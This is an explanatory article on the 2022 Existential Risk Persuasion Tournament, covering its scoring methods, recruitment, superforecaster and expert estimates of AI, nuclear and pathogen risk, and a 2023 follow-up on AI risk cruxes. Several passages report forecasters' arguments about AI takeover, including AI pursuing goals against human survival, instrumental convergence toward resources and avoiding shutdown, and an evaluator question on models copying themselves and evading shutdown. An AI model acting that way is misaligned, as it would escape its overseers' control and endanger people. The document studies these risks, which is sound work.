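# How superforecasters and domain experts weighed AI against other extinction risks in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

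## How the tournament was run and who took part

From June to October 2022, 169 people in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) estimated the chance that AI, nuclear war, pathogens and other causes would devastate or end humanity by 2100. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by that date was 0.38% among superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, and 3% among AI experts.

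The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the tournament and released the results in July 2023 with a short post, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Philip Tetlock, one of FRI's leaders, is a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania who has studied prediction for some forty years. In the Good Judgment Project, a series of government-funded tournaments, Tetlock and colleagues found that ordinary people could forecast as well as specialists, and in some fields perhaps better. They called the most accurate forecasters superforecasters. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, an economist who also helps lead FRI, said that typical questions were about who would win an election abroad, the price of gold, or whether a country would see protests. The answers were known within a year or two, and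 Karger said that superforecasters have stayed accurate on such questions.

It is unclear whether superforecasters' skill extends to questions about 2100. Before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good short-run proxies for the long-run outcome are hard to find. Most of what researchers know about good forecasting also comes from questions whose true probability is between 20% and 80%, and skill is harder to measure on rare events. When an unlikely event doesn't happen, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance looks almost as good as one who gave it one in a million. And if AI is changing so fast that only people at the frontier can follow it, a good record on elections and commodity prices may be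 a poor guide to how well someone can forecast AI.

When Karger and Tetlock applied for a grant in the summer of 2021, many people were citing a table of personal risk estimates from the philosopher Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, and the COVID-19 pandemic had made one of those risks vivid. The two researchers found no systematic survey of a large group of people that covered all the major risks.

### The four stages

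In the first stage, each participant forecast alone. The organisers then grouped superforecasters with other superforecasters, and experts with experts from all the fields in the tournament, and everyone could revise their forecasts. In the third stage, the organisers merged these teams, and superforecasters and experts argued with each other on an online platform and revised again. In the last stage, each team looked at other teams' forecasts and had a final chance to update.

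At every stage participants gave a number and a written rationale for it. Karger estimates that they wrote more than five million words. Each team also summarized the main arguments its members had made. Everyone had to answer the core questions about catastrophe and extinction, for the years 2030, 2050 and 2100. Each person also had to answer a random subset of 45 shorter-run questions, on matters such as the cost of the largest AI training run, and some answered all 45. FRI asked the question about engineered pathogens only in a survey after the main tournament, because its funders feared that discussing it might spread dangerous information.

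FRI took about six months to write the definitions. Earlier writers had used "AI risk" for anything from public annoyance to human extinction, and people using different definitions cannot usefully compare forecasts. The XPT defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity (roughly 800 million people at today's population) within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 humans remaining. A collapse that left 50 million survivors with no prospect of rebuilding would count only as a catastrophe. Ord would call it an existential catastrophe, a term he uses for any destruction of humanity's long-term potential. His figures and the tournament's therefore do not measure quite the same thing.

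### What participants were paid for

The recruitment call, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, offered participants between $2,000 and $10,000 each, depending on their engagement and accuracy. Some of the money went to cash prizes for persuasion, and teammates chose the winners by voting on whose comments and explanations had helped them most.

For the short-run questions, FRI could pay forecasters for accuracy. It set aside money for bonuses in 2024 and 2030 and used a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters expect their best score when they report what they really believe. The Brier score is the standard example. A forecaster who states a probability *p* takes a penalty of (1 − *p*)² if the event happens and *p*² if it does not. Someone who believes the chance is 30% and says so expects a penalty of 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. Reporting 10% or 50% instead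 raises the expected penalty to 0.25.

Under the Brier score, the expected penalty for misreporting a probability is the square of the difference between belief and report, which is tiny when both are near zero. A person who believes 0.38% and writes 3% loses less than a thousandth of a point. The score would therefore give forecasters little reason to report their true beliefs about extinction, even if someone could collect a reward based on it. In practice nobody can, and few people change their behaviour today for a bonus due in 2100.

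### Reciprocal scoring

For questions beyond 2030 FRI turned to reciprocal scoring, which pays people for predicting what other forecasters will say. It works like this.

1. Each participant states a personal estimate. No money depends on it.
2. The participant also predicts the typical answer of the superforecasters and the typical answer of the experts, without seeing either.
3. The organisers collect the real answers and compare the predictions with them.
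4. Participants whose predictions came closest earn the higher score.

Take an invented disaster. The superforecasters' median turns out to be 2% and the experts' 8%. Ana had predicted 3% and 10%, and so missed by one point and by two, three in all. Ben had predicted 6% and 9%, and missed by four and by one, five in all. Ana scores higher. Ana's personal estimate was 15%, far above both groups, while Ben's was 2%, exactly the superforecasters' median, but neither figure enters the calculation. (Adding up percentage points is a simplification, but the logic is the same.)

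Reciprocal scoring asks people to predict another group's answers, and how well it works depends on which group is chosen. A sensible person predicting what a random passer-by in New York would say about a hard question might write 50% and stop thinking. The same person predicting what careful forecasters will say after months of work has reason to work through the question too, since good reasoning should lead to much the same answer. Karger and colleagues tested this on 1,500 members of the public, using short-run questions whose answers soon became known. One group of 500 simply gave their views, another was paid for accuracy under a proper scoring rule, and the third was paid for predicting superforecasters' answers. Both paid groups did better than the unpaid one, and about equally well. This is decent evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try harder, but weak evidence about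 forecasts for 2100, because nobody knows whether a group that answers short-run questions well is also a good group to predict on questions eighty years out.

If everyone in the target group makes the same mistake, the scheme rewards forecasters for predicting that mistake. In the invented case, Ana beats Ben whether the true risk is one in a million or one in two. The scheme can also reward familiarity with one's own circle. Superforecasters earned higher reciprocal scores than experts in the XPT, but Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, traced the whole advantage to their better predictions of other superforecasters. The two groups predicted experts about equally well. Superforecasters are a small community who have spent years discussing forecasts with one another, and knowing one's colleagues well doesn't mean one can predict the future. This matters when weighing the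 two groups' estimates, because people with higher reciprocal scores also tended to give lower estimates of risk.

Sources differ on whether participants were paid for the headline forecasts. Hadshar describes the long-run forecasts as incentivized. Karger explains more exactly that participants were paid for predicting other people's estimates but not for giving their own, and that FRI's report mostly presents the unpaid estimates. The 0.38% and 3% figures are therefore unpaid estimates, though as far as anyone can tell they are sincere.

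### Recruitment and its weak points

FRI looked for experts in universities, companies and think tanks, through its own professional networks, and on blogs and Twitter. It invited anyone who had studied existential risk "formally or informally" and could give at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks, and told people who doubted their qualifications to apply anyway. More than 500 people applied. Two analysts sorted them by publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements. FRI ended up with 80 experts: 32 on AI, 12 on biological risk, 12 on nuclear risk, 9 on climate and 15 generalists who study long-run risks to humanity. AI had the most experts because it had the most questions. Even so, the 3% figure is the median of only 29 people's forecasts.

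The other 89 participants were superforecasters. Hadshar's post reverses the numbers, listing 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but its own table reports AI forecasts from 88 superforecasters.

Karger calls the participants a convenience sample of people willing to spend four months on the project. Katja Grace's surveys at the research group AI Impacts start from a defined list of computer science authors, so readers know which population the respondents came from. Karger also conceded to Rodriguez and Harris that the XPT's experts may have been younger than the word "expert" suggests, and that some had ties to effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good that has long treated AI as a major danger. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, against 9% of the superforecasters. If the movement attracts people who already worry about AI, or makes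 them worry, this would raise the experts' estimates and widen the gap with the superforecasters. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement suspected that the experts who agreed to take part may also be unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI could kill everyone, because superforecasters enter tournaments as a hobby but an academic would find it an odd way to spend a summer.

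Other kinds of selection would have narrowed the gap between the two groups. The most worried specialists may have been too busy working on the risks to spend fifty hours forecasting them, which would leave a calmer group of experts. Three superforecasters told Karger that they would not take part because they thought the experts were simply wrong about the danger. Their absence would have raised the superforecasters' median, if it had any effect. Karger is less concerned about selection among the experts because their answers resemble those in earlier surveys of specialists, though those surveys may have drawn on the same sort of volunteer.

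By the end of the tournament, 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters had dropped out, leaving 39 experts and 72 superforecasters who finished all four stages. Dropout probably had little effect on the gap between the two groups' published medians, because FRI kept forecasts from people who left. Its AI figures include 88 superforecasters, 16 more than finished, and nearly all the AI experts. If FRI had counted only those who finished, the expert median could have overstated expert concern, since less worried experts may have had less reason to stay. Dropout has a much greater effect on measures of how far people changed their minds, and Karger regards it as a big problem there. Experts who left early had no later chance to revise their forecasts, so the study may understate how far a full group would have shifted.

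Some participants questioned the effort and expertise that went into the forecasts. One recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast about pandemics, then waiting more than a week for comments from a team of a dozen mostly anonymous users whose notes looked hastily written. Another came away thinking that FRI had not been strict in selecting superforecasters. A participant from the sceptical side complained that most of the people worried about AI had only a surface understanding of machine learning. Karger, who read the exchanges as they happened, found some of them excellent and likened others to "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand." Karger still thinks that the XPT engaged experts and superforecasters more than any earlier study of these risks, but wishes it had asked fewer questions. People who put in little effort mostly keep their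 initial views, so low effort would tend to preserve any initial gap between the groups. Careless or badly informed answers could move either group's median up or down.

The Unjournal, which publishes expert evaluations of research, reviewed the report in 2024. David Reinstein and Anca Hanea wrote the summary, drawing on two anonymous evaluators. The Unjournal later had the AI model Claude compare the report with the journal article that followed in 2025, and that comparison, *Deep Analysis*, lists the evaluators' main points. The evaluators asked whether FRI had chosen its experts reasonably and dealt properly with dropout. They criticised a lack of training, although the recruitment call had promised a forecasting module that improved accuracy in a randomized trial. They also objected to the statistics. FRI's confidence intervals show how far a median might move with a different draw of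 similar participants, but do not measure any error that all the participants share.

One of the evaluators' worries was anchoring, where seeing a number pulls people's later answers toward it. FRI showed participants earlier published forecasts alongside the questions, including Ord's 10% for AI. One participant, who put AI extinction at 22%, suspected that others had treated 10% as the highest respectable answer and stayed below it. A shared anchor would lower high estimates and raise very low ones, making the two groups look closer together than they were.

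## What the two groups estimated for AI, nuclear war and pathogens

Superforecasters thought nuclear war was the most likely cause of a catastrophe by 2100 and AI the most likely cause of extinction. The estimates that experts gave for their own fields were highest for AI on both outcomes. In the table, AI experts estimate the risk from AI, nuclear experts the risk from nuclear weapons, and biorisk experts the risk from pathogens. The expert totals are medians across all the experts.

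| Cause | Superforecasters, catastrophe | Superforecasters, extinction | Experts, catastrophe | Experts, extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 12% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 8% | 0.55% |
| Pathogens | 1.8% | 0.012% | 3.85% | 1.01% |
| Non-anthropogenic (asteroids and other natural causes) | 0.05% | 0.0043% | not given | 0.004% |
| Total, any cause | 9.05% | 1% | 20% | 6% |

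The pathogen row is the sum of the medians for engineered and natural pathogens that Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*. Those medians come from a post-tournament survey that only seven biorisk experts completed. There were 13 nuclear experts.

### Where the gap was widest

The experts' median estimate for AI was about 5.6 times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and 7.9 times for extinction. In percentage points, the two groups differed most on AI, by 9.9 points for catastrophe and 2.6 for extinction.

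The two groups differed most, as a ratio, on engineered pathogens. Biorisk experts put the chance that these would end humanity at 1%, and superforecasters at 0.01%, a hundred times lower. Williams adds that FRI had also asked this question before the tournament. By the end, superforecasters had cut their estimate about tenfold, while the experts had raised theirs slightly. There were only seven experts, so replacing one or two of them could have changed their median a lot. The groups nearly agreed on the chance of a catastrophe from natural pathogens, which superforecasters put at 1% and experts at 0.85%.

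Williams also writes that every group ranked biorisk below AI and nuclear war, but that doesn't hold for extinction when specialists judge their own fields. The biorisk experts' estimate was 1.01%, nearly twice the nuclear experts' 0.55%.

The two groups' estimates for AI differed by a much larger factor for nearer dates. Hadshar gives median estimates for extinction from AI by 2030 of 0.0001% among superforecasters and 0.02% among AI experts, a factor of 200. Superforecasters put the risk at 0.03% by 2050 and 0.38% by 2100, so they placed more than nine-tenths of it in the second half of the century. They thought nuclear weapons were ten times as likely as AI to cause human extinction by 2030, but that AI was three times as likely as nuclear weapons to do so by 2050 and five times as likely by 2100.

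The nuclear estimates only partly support the idea that specialists exaggerate the dangers they study. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, nuclear experts and experts from other fields both put the chance of nuclear catastrophe at 8%. Nuclear experts put the chance of nuclear extinction at 0.55%, compared with 0.19% for experts from other fields, but generalists who study long-run risks put it higher still, at 0.7%.

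Experts and superforecasters gave almost the same median estimate for non-anthropogenic extinction, so experts were not more worried about every risk. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger called this agreement one of his favourite findings. He suggested that the risk is easier to estimate because the record of asteroid impacts gives forecasters a base rate, a frequency of past events to start from. Forecasters disagreed about the base rate for nuclear catastrophe, and AI has even less history to draw on. Most took the nuclear rate to be zero, while others counted Hiroshima and Nagasaki as one or two hostile uses in 77 years. One team noted that such choices can change an estimate tenfold or more.

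The Forecasting Research Institute reported in its announcement that people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear weapons. Some of the disagreement about AI may therefore come from a general difference in how fragile people think the world is.

### Why nuclear war leads on catastrophe and AI on extinction

The order changes because superforecasters thought an AI catastrophe was much more likely to kill everyone than a nuclear or pathogen catastrophe. Dividing their extinction median by their catastrophe median gives about 18% for AI, 2% for nuclear weapons and less than 1% for pathogens. These are ratios of medians, so they only roughly describe what any one person believed. But they fit the common argument that people in remote places would survive a nuclear war, whereas a hostile AI might keep searching for them.

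The same calculation for the experts gives 25% for AI, 7% for nuclear weapons and 26% for pathogens. The two groups' estimates of nuclear risk differed by a factor of two for catastrophe and by a factor of more than seven for extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that they disagreed more about nuclear winter, the cooling that soot from burning cities might cause, than about the chance of a nuclear conflict.

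### AI's share of the total

The share of risk that superforecasters attributed to AI depends on which total is used. AI makes up about 24% of the total catastrophe risk they estimated (2.13 out of 9.05) and 38% of the total extinction risk (0.38 out of 1). It makes up about 27% of catastrophe risk (2.13 out of 7.98) and 81% of extinction risk (0.38 out of 0.47) if the total is instead the sum of their estimates for the four named causes.

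The choice of total matters little for catastrophe but a lot for extinction, where the named causes add up to less than half of the stated 1%. The gap arises partly because the medians for individual causes need not add up to the median total. Suppose three forecasters each give a different cause a 1% chance and the other two causes no chance. Each forecaster's total is 1%, but the median for each cause is zero, and so is the sum of the medians.

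FRI also asked for the total as a separate question, so participants didn't have to make their estimates for individual causes match it. The total includes causes that FRI didn't ask about separately. The pathogen figures come from the later survey, which fewer people answered. So 38% and 81% are rough answers to slightly different questions, and the true share may lie outside the range between them.

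By either calculation, AI is the largest named cause of extinction but not of catastrophe. The superforecasters' medians imply that removing every named risk except AI would lower the risk of catastrophe by 5.85 percentage points, nearly three times the 2.13 points that AI adds. It would lower the risk of extinction by only 0.09 points, about a quarter of AI's 0.38. On these figures, people who mainly want to prevent extinction would have more risk to reduce by working on AI, while those who mainly want to prevent mass death would have more to reduce by working on the other named risks.

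The sum treats the causes as separate, but participants did not. The team rationales that Hadshar collected include AI-made pathogens and AI-started nuclear wars among the ways AI could cause a catastrophe. Some forecasters may therefore have counted a nuclear war started by AI under both AI and nuclear weapons. If they did, removing nuclear weapons would also remove some of the AI risk.

Biorisk experts gave engineered pathogens a higher chance of causing a catastrophe than superforecasters did, 3% against 0.8%. Yet their median forecast for bioweapon attacks killing more than 100,000 people by 2050 was zero, while superforecasters expected a small fraction of one such attack. These forecasts are also hard to reconcile, even allowing for their different dates. Williams suggests that the experts may not have connected their overall estimate with their estimates of particular attacks. Or they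 may have had in mind an AI releasing a pathogen, and assumed that an AI would not count as a "non-state actor", which FRI had defined as an individual, group or organization without official ties to a government.

The tournament also did not ask whether AI would make other disasters less likely. One team argued that AI might help people develop countermeasures to bioweapons as well as the weapons themselves. Participants gave all-things-considered estimates, so their figures for nuclear war and pathogens already include any such benefit, and nobody can separate it out. The 0.38% is an estimate of the harm AI might do, and does not show whether AI would raise or lower total extinction risk.

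Superforecasters ranked the three risks differently from Ord, who put the chance of existential catastrophe at 10% from AI, 3.3% from engineered pathogens and 0.1% from nuclear war. Superforecasters considered nuclear war much more dangerous than pathogens, and AI five times as dangerous as nuclear war, compared with a hundred times in Ord's estimates. Ord's broader definition and later end date, 2120, explain some of the difference in the size of the estimates, but probably not the reversed order of nuclear war and pathogens.

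### What changes if human-level AI arrives

After the tournament, FRI asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived by 2070. It defined this as meaning that "cheap AI systems are fully substitutable for human labor", or that AI had transformed the world about as deeply. The 78 superforecasters who replied gave a median estimate of 1% for extinction by 2100. Their median for AI extinction in the tournament, without that assumption, had been 0.225%. Among the AI experts, 23 of whom answered the new question, the median rose from 2% to 6%.

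Superforecasters gave a median 13% chance of AGI by 2070. Their estimate of the danger from AI, 0.225%, was low largely because they doubted that AGI would arrive in time. For a reader who is confident that it will, the relevant figure is nearer 1%.

The apparent fourfold rise among superforecasters may partly come from a change of question. In the tournament, FRI asked for the chance that AI would cause extinction. In the later survey, as Hadshar quotes it, FRI asked for "the probability of human extinction" without naming a cause. The answers, 1% and 6%, are the same as the two groups' estimates for extinction from any cause with no assumption about AGI. Taken literally, they could mean that AGI would add nothing to the total. It is more likely that people who had just spent months on these topics took the question to be about AI.

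The two groups' medians were proportionally much closer for extinction by 2200 if very powerful AI arrived by 2070 than for the risk from AI this century, where the experts' median was nearly eight times the superforecasters'. Given AGI by 2070, superforecasters put extinction by 2200 at 3% and experts put it at 7%. FRI also asked about "transformative AI", which it defined as AI that causes world output in some year to exceed the previous record by more than 15%. Given transformative AI by 2070, the medians were 3% and 5%.

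### The forecasters who best predicted others

Hadshar compares the top-scoring fifth of each group with the whole group to show how far estimates of AI risk fell as reciprocal scores rose. The top 16 superforecasters put AI extinction by 2100 at 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. The gap was much larger among AI experts. The whole group put extinction at 3% and catastrophe at 12%, while the top scorers put them at 0.24% and 3%. The top-scoring experts thought extinction less likely than the typical superforecaster did.

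If skill at predicting other people's forecasts is linked to skill at predicting events, this result is a reason to favour the low estimates. But the top fifth of the AI experts is only five people, so their median is one person's answer. The result could also arise because people often assume that others think roughly as they do. Someone with an unusually high estimate would then guess too high for everyone else and score badly, whether or not the estimate was right. The result weakens any claim that the experts all saw a danger that superforecasters had missed, but it is poor evidence that the danger is small.

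### Where participants would put money and people

Before and after the tournament, FRI asked participants how they would divide three things among the risks: an extra $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers, and $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything on them. Both groups gave AI the largest share every time, except that superforecasters put nuclear risk first and AI second when dividing the $50 billion in the final survey.

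Hadshar suggests that participants thought AI was underfunded. Someone can believe that preventing nuclear war deserves more money overall and still give the next dollar to AI, if AI already receives much less. The wording may also have contributed. FRI described the $10,000 as money for avoiding "X-risk" (existential risk) and the $50 billion as money for avoiding catastrophic risk. Superforecasters ranked AI first on extinction and nuclear war first on catastrophe. The wording can't be the whole explanation, because in the first survey superforecasters also ranked AI first for the $50 billion.

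These answers show that a superforecaster could put the chance of AI ending humanity at 0.38% and still think AI was the best area for a new researcher to work in. The two groups largely agreed on that priority.

### How far wording can move the numbers

FRI's survey of the public provides the strongest reason to distrust the exact figures. FRI recruited several hundred people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and asked them about the same risks. Their median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures fall between the superforecasters' and the experts'.

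FRI later showed the same people eight or ten events with known low probabilities, such as death by lightning, at about one in 300,000. Their median estimate for extinction from any cause then fell by a factor of 750,000, to one in 15 million. Their median for extinction from AI fell to one in 30 million, although nobody had given them a new argument about AI.

FRI's examples may have corrected one mistake, since many people have little feel for the difference between 2% and one in 300,000 and may write "2%" to mean "very unlikely". But the examples may also have created another. When FRI repeated the exercise without the lowest examples, several people chose the lowest number still on the list, perhaps to say that the risk was as small as possible, whatever the number.

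AI's share of the public's estimated extinction risk changed far less, from 40% before the examples to 50% after them. This is close to the superforecasters' 38%, measured against their stated total. The result proves little, because people could have produced it by accident if they picked the smallest number on offer. Still, it suggests that the survey numbers are more reliable for how people rank the risks than for how large the risks are.

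An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), replying in a personal capacity to readers of its announcement, thought superforecasters and experts would not have shifted as much, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. One reader agreed that the shift would be smaller but pointed out that it could still be large. If the superforecasters' estimates fell a thousandfold instead of nearly a millionfold, their 0.38% would become about one in 260,000. When Rodriguez interviewed Karger in 2024, FRI had not yet tried the experiment on either group.

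FRI's background material on AI showed the tournament's participants seven earlier forecasts and surveys. Four gave exactly 5%, one gave 10%, one gave a range from zero to 10%, and one gave 0.05%. The AI experts' first private median for extinction was 6%. The list may have influenced them, or they may already have agreed with the people on it. Superforecasters saw the same list and started at 0.5%, though their estimates might have been even lower without it.

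Researchers can at least test ways of asking about rare events on cases where the answer is known. During their interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that a given American would die from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. When Karger told her the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to one in 70,000. That was closer to the right answer, which is around one in 50,000, but Karger said that nobody yet knows whether such reference points improve forecasts on average.

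## Why debate did not bring the groups together

Teams in the XPT disagreed about whether AI could become able to kill everyone, and whether it would do so. In the rationales that Hadshar collected, some arguments for low estimates were that making AI models larger might stop producing big gains, and that people in remote places would be hard to kill. Some arguments for high estimates were that advanced AI might have goals that conflict with human survival, and that people might hand it control of important systems.

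*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) concluded that neither side had materially changed the other's views. Over the tournament, the AI experts' median estimate of extinction fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The experts moved towards the superforecasters' original estimate, while the superforecasters moved slightly further from the experts' original estimate.

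### What participants blamed

Some people blamed the format. With 59 questions, participants had little time for each, and they argued mostly through written comments, which were slow. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) quotes several such complaints. Damien Laird, a participant, recalled that team members commented less as the months went on. Peter McCluskey, another participant, wrote in *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2023) that none of the others seemed to have substantial expertise in machine learning. McCluskey also admitted to being unprepared to argue the worried side's case, because spending so much time on LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about AI, had made McCluskey forget that intelligent people thought recent advances were mostly hype.

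The blogger Scott Alexander suggested in *The Extinction Tournament* (2023) that many participants were new to the arguments about AI extinction, and that a couple of months of discussion, alongside a dozen other topics, might not be enough for even an intelligent person to absorb them.

If these explanations were right, a longer discussion of only AI among well-informed people should have brought the two sides closer.

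### The 2023 follow-up

FRI tried this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. It recruited 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts concerned about AI. Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each person had a video call with someone from the other group in which they had to summarize each other's views. Skeptics also read essays on AI risk and could question specialists from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that funded the study.

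FRI picked these 22 people because they disagreed, so their medians don't represent superforecasters or AI experts in general. All the skeptics had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT. They had already been exposed to the opposing arguments for months without being convinced, which made them hard to persuade. FRI found the concerned participants through Open Philanthropy's staff and the wider effective altruism community, and experts from elsewhere might have argued differently.

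The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. FRI defined an existential catastrophe as extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below one million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The skeptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

Much of that small movement had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six cited how governments and the public had begun to respond to AI risk in the weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, and one of these three went from 60% to 30%. Another had come to think that an AI might take over without killing everyone, partly because of discussions on the project's forum. Among the skeptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one who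 corrected a typo. The largest rise, from 0.4% to 1.1%, came from a skeptic who had started to worry about a period when AIs would be gaining control over people but would not yet be clearly superior to them.

The groups also disagreed when the question did not require human extinction. When FRI asked for the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the skeptics' median was 1% and the concerned group's was 32%.

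Rosenberg and colleagues considered four possible reasons for the disagreement: poor engagement, different expectations for the years to 2030, different expectations for the longer term, and differences in worldview that go beyond AI.

### Whether the groups understood each other

The follow-up did more to rule out poor engagement than any other explanation for the continued disagreement. At the end, FRI asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side, and each group's summary of its opponents' case closely matched what the opponents had written. Concerned participants could explain that extinction requires many things to go wrong, that killing everybody is hard, and that the arguments for AI risk are mostly theoretical. Skeptics could explain that progress has been faster than many people predicted, and that nobody yet knows how to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems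 pursue the goals their developers intend. They could also explain instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would all find it useful to gain resources and avoid being switched off. Skeptics added an argument that the concerned group seldom made, that even an unlikely disaster deserves great caution if it is bad enough.

In their summary, Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence that the groups understood each other, but in their conclusion they call it strong. "Moderate" seems right, because a person can summarize an argument accurately without seeing why anyone finds it convincing, and some participants complained that the other side had misunderstood them. Of the 11 concerned participants, six were satisfied with the skeptics as a group and three were dissatisfied. The study was also a better test of whether the skeptics had missed something than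 of whether the concerned group had, because the skeptics did the extra reading and spent more than twice as long on the project.

### How to measure a crux

The participants' main task was to look for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their estimates on a larger question. Most of these had to be answerable by 2030. Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas. FRI turned the most promising into forecasting questions and asked for the chance that the answer to each would be yes, and the chance of an AI catastrophe if it was.

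A good crux needs an uncertain answer that would make a real difference. Rosenberg and colleagues combine the two in a measure called the value of information. Write *p* for someone's current estimate of the risk and *q* for the estimate they would hold after learning the answer. The gain from moving from *p* to *q* is

*q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)).

This is how much the person would expect their score to improve under a rule that scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true outcome. The value of information is the average of the gains from a yes and a no, weighted by how likely each answer is.

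In one of the report's examples, a concerned participant puts the risk at 25% and identifies a crux question with a 20% chance of being answered yes. A yes would lower the estimate to 6.2%, and a no would raise it to 29.7%. The weighted average is still 25%, because anyone who expects their estimate to rise or fall should change it now. With logarithms to base 10, the gain is about 0.0536 for a yes and 0.0025 for a no, so the value of information is 0.2 × 0.0536 + 0.8 × 0.0025, or about 0.013. That is about 5% of the 0.244 that the participant would gain by learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen.

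That was typical of the best questions. For each person's most informative question, Rosenberg and colleagues found a median of 5.3% of the maximum in the concerned group and 9.5% among the skeptics.

### Why events before 2030 would settle so little

The most informative question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For skeptics, this was whether superforecasters would raise their median estimate of AI extinction risk to 5% or more, and for concerned participants, whether three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates. The median skeptic's estimate would not change at all if those researchers halved theirs. Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that participants would simply be deferring to people like themselves. They think it more likely that participants expect people whose reasoning they trust to change their minds only for good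 reasons.

Some popular topics mattered very little. The median person in each group would learn nothing from whether US economic growth averaged at least 4% from 2023 to 2030, or whether the US government began requiring AI systems to be tested before release.

Rosenberg and colleagues also measured whether the answer to a question would bring two people's views closer together, for all 121 pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant. The best shared crux was whether METR or a similar evaluator would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could work out how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in real-world conditions. METR is an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. This question was the best crux for 49 of the pairs.

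| | Blake's estimate of the risk | Yael's estimate of the risk | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| At present | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If the evaluator finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If it does not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake put the chance of a yes at 15% and Yael put it at 31.5%, which combine to about 22%. Using that figure to weight the gaps expected after a yes and after a no gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points, one point below the current 22.7. Rosenberg and colleagues measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale, where it falls by 5.35%, and they report this as 1.2 of the 22.7 points.

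A yes would widen the gap between Blake and Yael. The expected narrowing comes entirely from a no, which would reassure Yael and barely change Blake's forecast. Other skeptics would react more strongly than Blake. The median skeptic would go from 0.1% to 1% after a yes, but thought a yes had only a 1% chance of happening.

Anyone with a very low estimate also cannot consistently expect to raise it much. A skeptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can consistently give at most a 10% chance of later putting it above 1%, because a higher chance would by itself imply a current estimate above 0.1%.

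A crux could in principle resolve much more of the disagreement. Suppose one person puts the risk at 1% and another at 40%, but both would put it at 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030 and below 1% if it did not. Because they agree about what such growth would mean, learning whether it happened would remove nearly all of their disagreement. The real participants did not agree about this. FRI asked them about a year of growth above 15% by 2070. The median concerned participant gave this a 43% chance and the median skeptic 2%. Ten of the 22 said that it would raise their estimate of the risk, eight that it would lower it, and four that it would make no difference. Some thought such growth would show that people could control powerful AI, and others thought it would show that dangerous AI was on its way.

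As of December 2026, the evaluator question is still open. Blake and Yael could expect their disagreement to narrow if the answer is no, but that cannot be known until the end of 2030. AI systems can work unaided for far longer than they could in 2023, but the answer is yes only if an evaluator establishes all three abilities. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement argued that the condition about avoiding shutdown could be much harder to meet than the other two, depending on how strictly one reads it.

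All of these figures depend on people knowing how they would react to events that haven't happened, and there are signs that they don't. FRI asked twice how participants would react if AI caused two disasters of increasing size by 2030. After about ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said the disasters would raise the risk of existential catastrophe to 37%. After about an hour's thought, the median was 17%, lower than the group's estimate without any such disasters. Concerned participants also tended to say that particular new policies would not change their estimates much, yet three of them lowered their estimates during the project because of the political response to AI.

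### What the groups expected after 2030

Both groups thought powerful AI would probably arrive by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the skeptics and 88% in the concerned group. FRI defined powerful AI as AI that outperforms people at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work. The groups disagreed about what would follow. They were asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, and the median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the skeptics, three of whom said it would never happen.

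Skeptics gave several reasons for expecting a long delay. AI might do most mental tasks but still need people for many important ones, as with self-driving cars. Robots might improve much more slowly than software, and an AI without physical abilities would find it hard to gain power over physical resources. Societies might also not use powerful AI widely, either by choice or because it was too expensive. Skeptics gave this a 20% chance of happening by 2100, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

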